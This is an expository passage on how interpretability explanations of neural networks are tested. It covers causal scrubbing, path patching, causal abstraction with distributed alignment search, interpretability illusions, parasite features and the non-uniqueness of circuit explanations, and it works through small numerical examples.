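Scores such as 35% and 89% have no fixed meaning, so they can't be judged poor or good on their own. In the example with two numbers, a program that always answers "yes" is wrong 25% of the time, so it would score 33%, the same as the hypothesis that only A matters.

Redwood Research tested a simplified description of a three-layer transformer trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested. In this description, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. A third head checks that no stretch at the end of the string has more opening than closing parentheses. With added detail about how the heads get this information, the description recovered 72% of the loss.

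The network's own loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30. A score of 72% corresponded to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the test strings were properly nested, so a program that ignores the string and always gives "nested" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-0.26 \ln 0.26 - 0.74 \ln 0.74 \approx 0.573.$$

That is less than half the loss of the description, and on the same scale the constant guess would score 87%.

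The scale is so generous because the network is extremely confident. With shuffled answers it is still right 61% of the time, but each mistake adds an average of about 11 to the total loss, while the constant guess never adds more than 1.35 for any string. The researchers defended their description on these grounds and expected it to beat the constant guess easily if its confidence were adjusted, though they did not report trying this. Another of their experiments supports them, because it tested a less complete description that contained real information and found a loss that mostly measured overconfidence. The loss was 0.56, hardly better than the constant guess, but the description classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "not nested".

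A description can also get a high score while missing a step, and you may not be able to tell from the score. An early version of the description recovered 88% without the check on the first parenthesis, compared with 93% with it.

The score can even rise for a bad reason. In one experiment, the researchers made a hypothesis stricter by allowing the components of a signal to come from different strings instead of one. Stricter hypotheses permit more swaps and should score lower, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the components had obscured a different signal that the hypothesis wrongly ignored, so the researchers did not accept the gain as genuine. They proposed letting an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits.

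Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project and criticized the skip-trigram account, wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by their uses, such as whether they help people find inputs on which the network fails. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris said its main contribution was negative results, which had led the team to give up interpretability research.

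### Errors that cancel

Another problem comes from averaging. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis holds that the last number does not matter, so the test replaces it at random:

| Effect of the swap | Share of cases | Error |
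|---|---|---|
| The last number stays the same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly, because swaps can then more easily improve its answers by accident.

Comparing the losses case by case exposes the mistake. The error changes by 2 in half of the cases and by nothing in the others, an average change of 1. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use this comparison in a simpler test. Path patching needs only two inputs at a time. Paths that matter according to the hypothesis carry the reference input, and all others carry the second input. The proportion explained is

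$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{network}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{network}}|},$$

where the baseline treats every path under study as irrelevant.

They retested induction in a two-layer model of the same design as before, using ordinary web text without selecting passages where induction helps. The textbook description explained 28.2%. Adding paths from the current and neighbouring tokens raised this to 55.2%, and a further addition raised it to 73.5%.

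The further addition covered what the researchers call parroting, in which one induction head makes some earlier tokens more likely to appear again, whether or not the current token matches an earlier one. This helps predict names, which tend to recur. Olah had regarded Redwood's earlier refinements as a more precise account of one behavior, not as evidence that induction heads do several unrelated things. Parroting is closer to a separate behavior, although Olah also classed induction heads as a type of copying head and expected them to do some general copying.

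One passage in the test mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". The full model wrongly predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on "Jazz". This would improve the description's score under average loss, but it counts as a difference from the network under path patching.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that a poor hypothesis can look almost perfect when the network is confident. They suggest using the loss from guessing by class frequency as the baseline. With that baseline, the 72% score for the description of the parenthesis checker would fall to about −113%.

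### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets

These tests used the same kind of text throughout. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified version of a network matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten deep, and scored them on choosing the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. The trained networks were perfect on familiar bracket patterns with new bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

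The networks appeared to use a readable algorithm. The first attention layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses this depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one, so the researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
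- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score, which they call one-hot attention.

They then ran each simplified version, or proxy, in place of the original layer. A proxy with only four directions made almost the same predictions as the network on familiar patterns, but its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, where the network was still nearly perfect. Clustering also worked less well on new patterns and deeper nesting. Someone who had studied only these proxies would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

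The proxies seemed to keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. That feature is enough when brackets are never more than two deep, but it can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 3. Both the network and a proxy with eight directions tended to make this kind of mistake, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The proxy also failed on some brackets 11 and 12 deep that the network handled correctly.

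One-hot attention had the opposite fault. It matched the network well on new patterns but did slightly better than the network on deeper nesting. The network sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made the wrong prediction, because it spread too much attention over other brackets. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each, the other type can win with 60%, while a one-hot version would choose correctly. Describing the layer as "attends to the matching bracket" therefore overestimates how well it handles deeper nesting.

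Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. They reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the full network got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. They saw no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

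The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head to 16 of its 64 dimensions left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unseen language. The researchers found evidence that this was an induction head. Copying unfamiliar words seems to require more detail than copying familiar ones, although copying is the part of the head's behavior that a short description captures best.

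Part of the gap may come from fitting the proxies to too narrow a sample. More varied data could help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a network may represent a feature weakly even if that feature is essential on unusual inputs. Any method that keeps the strongest patterns will tend to drop such a feature.

### Explaining one distribution or the whole network

Olah and researchers at Redwood disagreed about whether an explanation should cover only a stated set of inputs or everything the network might do. The argument for fixing the input distribution first is that a claim about behavior is otherwise too vague to test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behavior as a set of inputs and outputs from a specific dataset, because the same part of a network can behave differently on different data. Stating the dataset also discourages people from using evidence for a narrow claim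 to support a broad one.

Olah's main worry was that narrow explanations could be misleading as well as incomplete. In Anthropic's early days, Olah had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and had immediately seen interesting patterns and begun to form a partial explanation. The explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the components that seemed to do arithmetic also had other functions, which were often their main ones. Olah called this investigation casual and much less rigorous than causal scrubbing, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

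Olah preferred a global account, which describes the mechanism itself and can then be applied to any distribution. In the earlier comparison with proteins, the table of binding affinities is a global account. A list of which proteins block which in a particular cell is simpler but of little use when a new protein appears.

Global accounts are hard to get, however. The QK and OV tables of a one-layer transformer, together with the softmax, provide one, but the tables have billions of entries. Critics also replied that the account of induction heads itself described what certain heads do only on text where induction is possible. Olah answered that most induction heads mainly do induction on ordinary text too, but he based this on informal inspection of many random passages. Where a narrow study was unavoidable, he leaned towards training a small network on the narrow task rather than studying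 a large model on a small part of its data, because the small network has no other training data on which its parts could be doing something else.

The disagreement matters most when people use an explanation to predict a network's behavior on new inputs. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one side argued that an explanation should show why a network does well on average and could omit effects that amount to noise. The other side replied that a leftover circuit with no net effect on one distribution might be essential or very harmful on another.

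A majority vote shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's answer is decided by a majority vote among nine of its parts, which always agree on the test data. A description that includes only five of them scores 100%, since five votes are a majority. On new inputs those five might split three to two, and the result would then depend on the four parts left out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar example to explain that their score measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient, and they make no claims beyond the distribution they tested. Limiting a claim to one distribution is sound, but the bracket experiments show that a nearly perfect score on that distribution can be a poor predictor of performance on another.

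### Testing predictions on changed inputs

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what will happen when the input changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) applied this test to unexpected behavior that an automated system found in language models. The system edited the prompts to find the behavior's cause. AI agents then predicted the effects of such edits, some using interpretability tools that read the model's activations and others using only the transcript. The agents with tools did no better than those without. This result applies only to those tools and agents, and there could still be a correct account of the mechanism that the tools didn't reveal. But unlike loss recovered, this test requires an explanation to improve on the predictions someone could make by reading the text carefully.

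Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had more success predicting which bracket rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings, but they could compare 270 networks trained on the same task. Most explanations are based on far fewer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single moment in training. If someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it, or whether it would appear again with another random seed. A description can therefore fail on a new network as well as on new text.

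Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that developers could treat such failures as a warning, even if the network's outputs still look normal. If a description explains a behavior throughout training but stops explaining it after release, the network may be producing the same outputs in a different way.

Causal scrubbing and path patching mostly check that permitted swaps leave a network's performance unchanged. In another kind of test, researchers replace an important intermediate value and predict how the answer should change. Geiger (2025) covers both kinds of test with one theory, causal abstraction, which treats a description as a simplified causal model of the network.

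## Matching a network's states to an algorithm's variables

Causal abstraction is the most developed formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It compares how the network and the algorithm respond when someone changes an intermediate value. For example, if an algorithm first computes $a+b$, changing that sum changes the final answer in a predictable way. If a network implements the algorithm, editing the corresponding part of its state should change its answer in the same way. Most of the controversy is about how to decide which part of the state corresponds to each variable.

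### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers in two steps:

$$s = a + b, \qquad y = s + c.$$

The algorithm can be written as a causal graph with three input nodes, an inner node $s$ and an output node $y$, with arrows into each node from the values it depends on. We can override a node, for instance by setting $s$ to 8 regardless of $a$ and $b$, and then compute the rest as usual.

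An interchange intervention changes a value in the calculation for one input, the base, by replacing it with the corresponding value from a second input, the source. With the base (2, 3, 4), $s$ is 5 and the answer is 9. With the source (1, 7, 6), $s$ is 8 and the answer is 14. Putting the source's $s$ into the base's calculation gives $8 + 4 = 12$, which differs from both original answers. If the algorithm added $b+c$ first, swapping that sum would instead give $2 + 13 = 15$. Swaps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer on every input when nothing is swapped.

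Now suppose a network computes the same sum with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.6(a+b) - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8(a+b) + 0.6c, \qquad y = -0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2.$$

Each neuron mixes $a+b$ with $c$, so copying a single neuron from the source does not produce 12:

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.2 | 6.4 | 9 |
| Source | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ | 0 | 6.4 | 8.96 |
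| Base with the source's $h_2$ | −0.2 | 10 | 14.04 |
| Base with the source's $s$ | 1.6 | 8.8 | 12 |

The last row needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Here a rotation works, since $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 = s$ and $-0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2 = c$. The rotation turns the base's state into (5, 4) and the source's into (8, 6). Replacing the 5 with the 8 gives (8, 4). Rotating back gives (1.6, 8.8), and the network then outputs 12.

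Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map must be invertible so that researchers can translate the edited state back. Each variable also needs its own coordinates. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own set of neurons. The adding network doesn't meet that definition unless rotations are allowed. The full theory also covers setting variables to any value, but experiments usually use only values that some input produces.

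Unlike a probe, a swap tests directly whether $s$ affects the output.

### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Atticus Geiger and coauthors introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to find it by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to reserve for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output after the swap.
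3. Rotate both activation vectors, copy the reserved coordinates from source to base, rotate back and run the rest of the network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention in these terms.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
5. After many repetitions, measure accuracy on new pairs.

For a variable with one dimension, the search only has to find a direction $v$ of length 1. The edited state is

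$$h_{\text{base}} + \bigl(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\bigr)\,v.$$

In the adding network, $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The two dot products are 8 and 5, so the swap adds three times $v$ to the base's state.

An early success involved a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists had proposed that people check whether the objects in each pair match and then compare the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers could not match these steps to sets of neurons in the trained network, but found them by rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

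The method's weakness is in step 4, where the search optimizes the same effect that researchers later count as evidence. The search may therefore find a direction that produces the effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

### A path that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how this can happen. It copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

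$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The output normally comes from the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could affect the output but is zero for every input. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap looks perfect, although the third unit still holds the base's value, because the variation in the disconnected unit activated the dormant one.

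They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the full-sentence form of the task that Adhikari later reduced to bare names. The text mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model should predict the other. Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The researchers searched for the signal in the MLP activations in layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Their main measure was the percentage by which a swap reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the swap.

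| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. The direction found in this layer got most of its effect from these dimensions. Replacing all the activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, which suggests that the layer does not normally carry the signal. A direction with an even stronger effect could also be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

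Geiger and other developers of the method disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024), arguing that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the third unit is clearly the correct choice, yet its direction in the three-unit space has a component that cannot affect the output. With that component removed, swapping 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

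That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. This part is shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, brings the output back to 5. But rescaling has the same result for the suspect direction, and without rescaling the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good one. Either way, the test does not separate the good direction from the suspect one in this network, so the objection still holds. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

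Wu and colleagues conclude from the example that inputs will usually produce activations that vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Their own runs gave almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they interpreted 4% as a failure to find the variable at all. The logit measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point and argued that several components usually contribute to a signal, so three contributions of this size would flip the answer.

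A second experiment, on factual recall, had a more serious flaw, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues replied that this tests only whether the model can return the source's answer, and that the direction probably overfits that pair. The evidence from GPT-2 therefore shows that a search can create an effect in a layer that normally contributes almost nothing, but not that such an effect can reach high accuracy on new examples.

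### When the map can be anything

Rotations are only one type of alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
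- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The second assumption excludes the two-neuron adding network. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4) give it the same hidden state, but $b+c$ is 7 for the first and 8 for the second, so no map from the hidden state can recover $b+c$. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption if rounding is ignored.

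The proof constructs a map that contains the answers. Take a larger adding network that keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ distinct but never computes $b+c$, and try to align it with the algorithm that does:

1. The states that inputs produce are countable, so the map can give each one its own code number and write a code for the whole state in every coordinate. Say the base (2, 3, 4) has code 17 and the source (1, 7, 6) has code 42.
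2. Copy the coordinate reserved for $b+c$ from the source to the base. The result contains both 42 and 17, a combination that no single input produces.
3. This combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, which is 15.
4. Nothing has yet fixed how the map should translate the new combination back into activations. Choose any unused state from which the network outputs 15. There are uncountably many such states and only countably many combinations, so an unused one is always available.

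For a network with several layers, the proof repeats this construction in each layer. The network passes every swap because the map works like a lookup table of correct answers.

Such a map is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps, using invertible neural networks in place of rotations. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents the two comparisons there in an easily manipulated form. The more powerful maps eliminated this difference between layers, but they also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

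The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and a name-completion task like the one for GPT-2. The algorithm's inner variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task in training, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee this result. Random weights can still preserve which names appeared and in what order, and a powerful map can do the rest of the computation.

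Two findings make this problem less serious. Rotations were almost perfectly accurate only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. The non-linear maps had low accuracy on names that were not in their training data. This suggests that they had learned facts about particular names, so testing on new swaps is not enough if the swaps reuse the same names.

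Some networks may encode variables non-linearly, in which case a rotation would miss them. A more powerful map could find these variables, but it could also appear to find variables that the network does not encode. Sutter and colleagues compare this dilemma to the older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be. They expect the choice of map to depend on what researchers have reason to believe about how a particular network encodes information.

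### Joining two unrelated directions

Restricting maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can combine a direction that detects one thing with a direction that steers another. Swaps along the combined direction then make it seem that the network connects the two.

Their main example is a false grammar rule that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Suppose a network's neuron $g$ is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but has no connections to later layers. Another direction, $n$, controls the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both.

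A linear map can use $g$ and $n-g$ as its coordinates. The man's state, $(g, n) = (-1, -1)$, becomes $(-1, 0)$, and the woman's, $(1, -1)$, becomes $(1, -2)$. Copying the first coordinate from the woman's state to the man's gives $(1, 0)$, which means $g = 1$ and $n = 1$. The network then continues the man's sentence with "are", although gender has no effect on its verbs in normal use.

A rotation cannot do this here. Swapping along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the gender axis changes $n$ by $\sin 2\theta$, which is at most 1, and a change of 1 only brings $n$ to the boundary at 0. If $g$ were 3 and −3, a rotation would be enough. Sutter and colleagues prove a general version for invertible linear maps. It requires a direction that separates the inputs, a direction that steers the output, and inputs of each class that lie close enough together relative to the distance the swap must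 cover. A similar theorem for rotations has stricter conditions.

The researchers tested the false rule on a Pythia model with a billion weights that handles real grammatical agreement well. Rotations had some effect but did not align the features consistently. Adding a small linear map on two of the rotated dimensions had strong effects across layers.

To interpret this map, they moved sentences to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, and the verb changed along the perpendicular diagonal. When they trained the same kind of map on actual number agreement, each sentence already lay in the region that produced its verb.

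No researcher would propose the gender rule, and a much simpler check rules it out. The network continues both sentences with "is", so it does not compute the function the rule describes. Two-digit addition is a harder case because the proposed variable is plausible. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits and records whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should therefore give 81.

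Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these additions right. A benchmark of interpretability methods had proposed the carry variable, but rotations could not align it with the model's states. Sutter and colleagues found strong alignment when they used the extra two-dimensional map. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the one that raised or lowered the answer by 10. The same method could also make the carry variable change the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

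Removing both dimensions from the model's activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy averaged 99.12% after removing two random dimensions instead. This is good evidence that the model does not depend on the first pair to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The result weakens the case for this alignment, but it does not rule out that the model uses the algorithm, because the model might still represent the carry in another form.

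Parasite features differ from the dormant paths that Makelov and colleagues described. The steering direction can be active in ordinary use, as the one for verb number is, and the detecting direction can matter for other tasks. The edited state may therefore resemble one that the network produces for another input, so a check for unusual activations could miss a parasite feature, though it might expose a dormant path.

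### Deciding which maps are legitimate

Philosophers debated a similar problem before deep learning. If a physical system implements a program whenever someone can match its sequence of states to the program's, then almost any system implements almost any program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made arguments of this type. David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those between the program's parts. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem about unrestricted maps shows that a causal test can be trivial too.

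Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. After a map from this class translates the network's variables, groups of the translated variables must behave like the algorithm's variables under interventions. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class.

Whether one circuit implements another's algorithm can depend on which interventions count as legitimate. For example, two circuits can compare two pairs of objects in different ways. The first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second checks the first pair, calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies it to the output. An invertible translation turns the second circuit into the first, because the first pair's result and the final answer together reveal whether the second pair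 matches. In the first circuit, testing how the first pair's result affects the answer means setting one variable. In the second, it also means rewiring the final calculation so that it depends only on the second pair. The second circuit implements the first one's algorithm if and only if such rewiring is a legitimate intervention.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of map should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They want computational explanations to identify what makes a difference to behavior and to answer questions about what would happen under different conditions, and they stress prediction and generalization. By this standard, the map that failed on unfamiliar names explains little. They also adopt the condition that a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries. The disconnected neuron therefore doesn't represent gender,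 because the network never uses the information about gender that it carries.

This defence gives a reason to reject bad maps after examining them, but it doesn't specify good ones in advance. Most work on language models assumes that rotations or other linear maps are enough. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they repeat sequences. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of representation preserve an abstraction that is already given. Researchers who have a good map can use this result to tell which other maps are equivalent to it, but they need other evidence that the first map is good.

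### What high and low accuracy establish

High accuracy shows that, on the swaps tested, editing the chosen part of the network changes its answers as the algorithm predicts. This is useful to anyone who wants to steer the network, even if the map is parasitic. High accuracy alone does not support the mechanism claim, which is about how the network reaches its answers when nobody edits it. It also does not rule out that another algorithm would score just as well.

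Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream with a search that used only the model's outputs, and they also gathered the kind of additional evidence that is needed. They calculated which direction most affects the attention of the later heads that choose a name. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the heads known to produce the signal write to the learned direction. This evidence comes from the weights and attention heads, so it is partly independent of the search.

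Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the search may have covered too small a part of the network. Wu and colleagues tried to align the position of the repeated name with each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, but the combined output of that attention layer scored about 48%. The signal was spread across heads, so a researcher who tested only individual heads would have concluded that it was absent.

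## Rival explanations and untrained networks as controls

Researchers can further test a claim about a network's mechanism by checking whether a rival explanation scores just as well and by running the same method on an untrained network.

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the test being used. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed this term from statistics and found that explanations of even very small networks are rarely identifiable.

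### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer can go through the candidate explanations one by one. They searched in two ways:

- Circuit first. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that links the inputs to the output. The researchers ran each circuit on its own, with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted if a cutoff on the unit's activation always gave the gate's value. The circuits had 536 readings each on average, or about 45,500 in total.
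- Algorithm first. They took two logic formulas for XOR, matched the formulas' intermediate gates to units in the network, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

A smaller network shows how one unit can have several readings. For input bits $A$ and $B$, let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ A+B-0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 1.5-A-B), \qquad y = 3 - 2h_1 - 2h_2.$$

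| Number of ones in the input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.25, $h_1$ means "at least one bit is 1" and $h_2$ means "not both", and the output is 1 when both statements are true. With a cutoff of 1, $h_1$ means "both bits are 1" and $h_2$ means "neither is", and the output is 1 when both statements are false. Both readings fit every input, but they differ on which unit detects that both bits are 1.

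Swaps can distinguish the two readings in this case. Copying $h_1$ from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0) changes the hidden state to (1.5, 0.5) and the output to −1, which counts as 0. The reading with the cutoff of 1 predicts this, because $h_1$ now means "both bits are 1". The other reading predicts 1, because "at least one" and "not both" are still true. This second reading is wrong about every such swap between inputs with different numbers of ones, while the cutoff reading is always right.

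Other readings hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network. The first two differ only in the output gate, and the two versions of that gate give different outputs only for a combination of input values that the gate never receives.

In the same network, 4 of 56 possible formulas passed the interchange test. All four compute whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, although two of them repeat a check and some replace a gate with its negation. The algorithms they describe are therefore more alike than the raw counts suggest. The algorithm's location in the network was more ambiguous, since either of two units could serve as the "at least one" check.

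### Network size and training

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit figures are underestimates because this experiment covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

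Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this, since a network that computes more gates has fewer unused components. Training to a lower loss made little difference. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

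Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but repeated searches can show whether a method keeps finding the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was a form of induction, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data.

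The circuits differed in their connections, even when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with equally common tokens. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that the different circuits carry out the same computation.

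They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

This reassuring result may not hold for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

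### Matching brackets without a stack

People may also find a familiar algorithm in a network because they know to look for it. Programs usually match brackets with a stack. They add each opening bracket to a list and remove the latest one when they reach its closing bracket. A transformer can do something similar by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and the networks that Friedman and colleagues simplified appeared to do this. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can also match brackets with attention patterns that look nothing like a stack.

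The main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a network can be correct on inputs of every length only if the two brackets in each matched pair cancel each other's contributions to the second layer's attention output. Otherwise, enough matched pairs would outweigh the unmatched bracket that determines the answer. If the pairs do cancel, there are weights for the rest of the network that make it correct.

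Even uniform attention, which weights every position equally, can meet this condition. The network can keep one number for each depth. An opening round bracket adds 1 to the number for its depth and a closing one subtracts 1, while square brackets do the reverse. For "[()(", the total is −1 at depth 1 and $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ at depth 2. Uniform attention averages over the four positions, giving −0.25 and 0.25. The deepest nonzero number is positive, so the next closing bracket must be round. Adding more matched pairs moves these averages closer to zero but never changes their signs.

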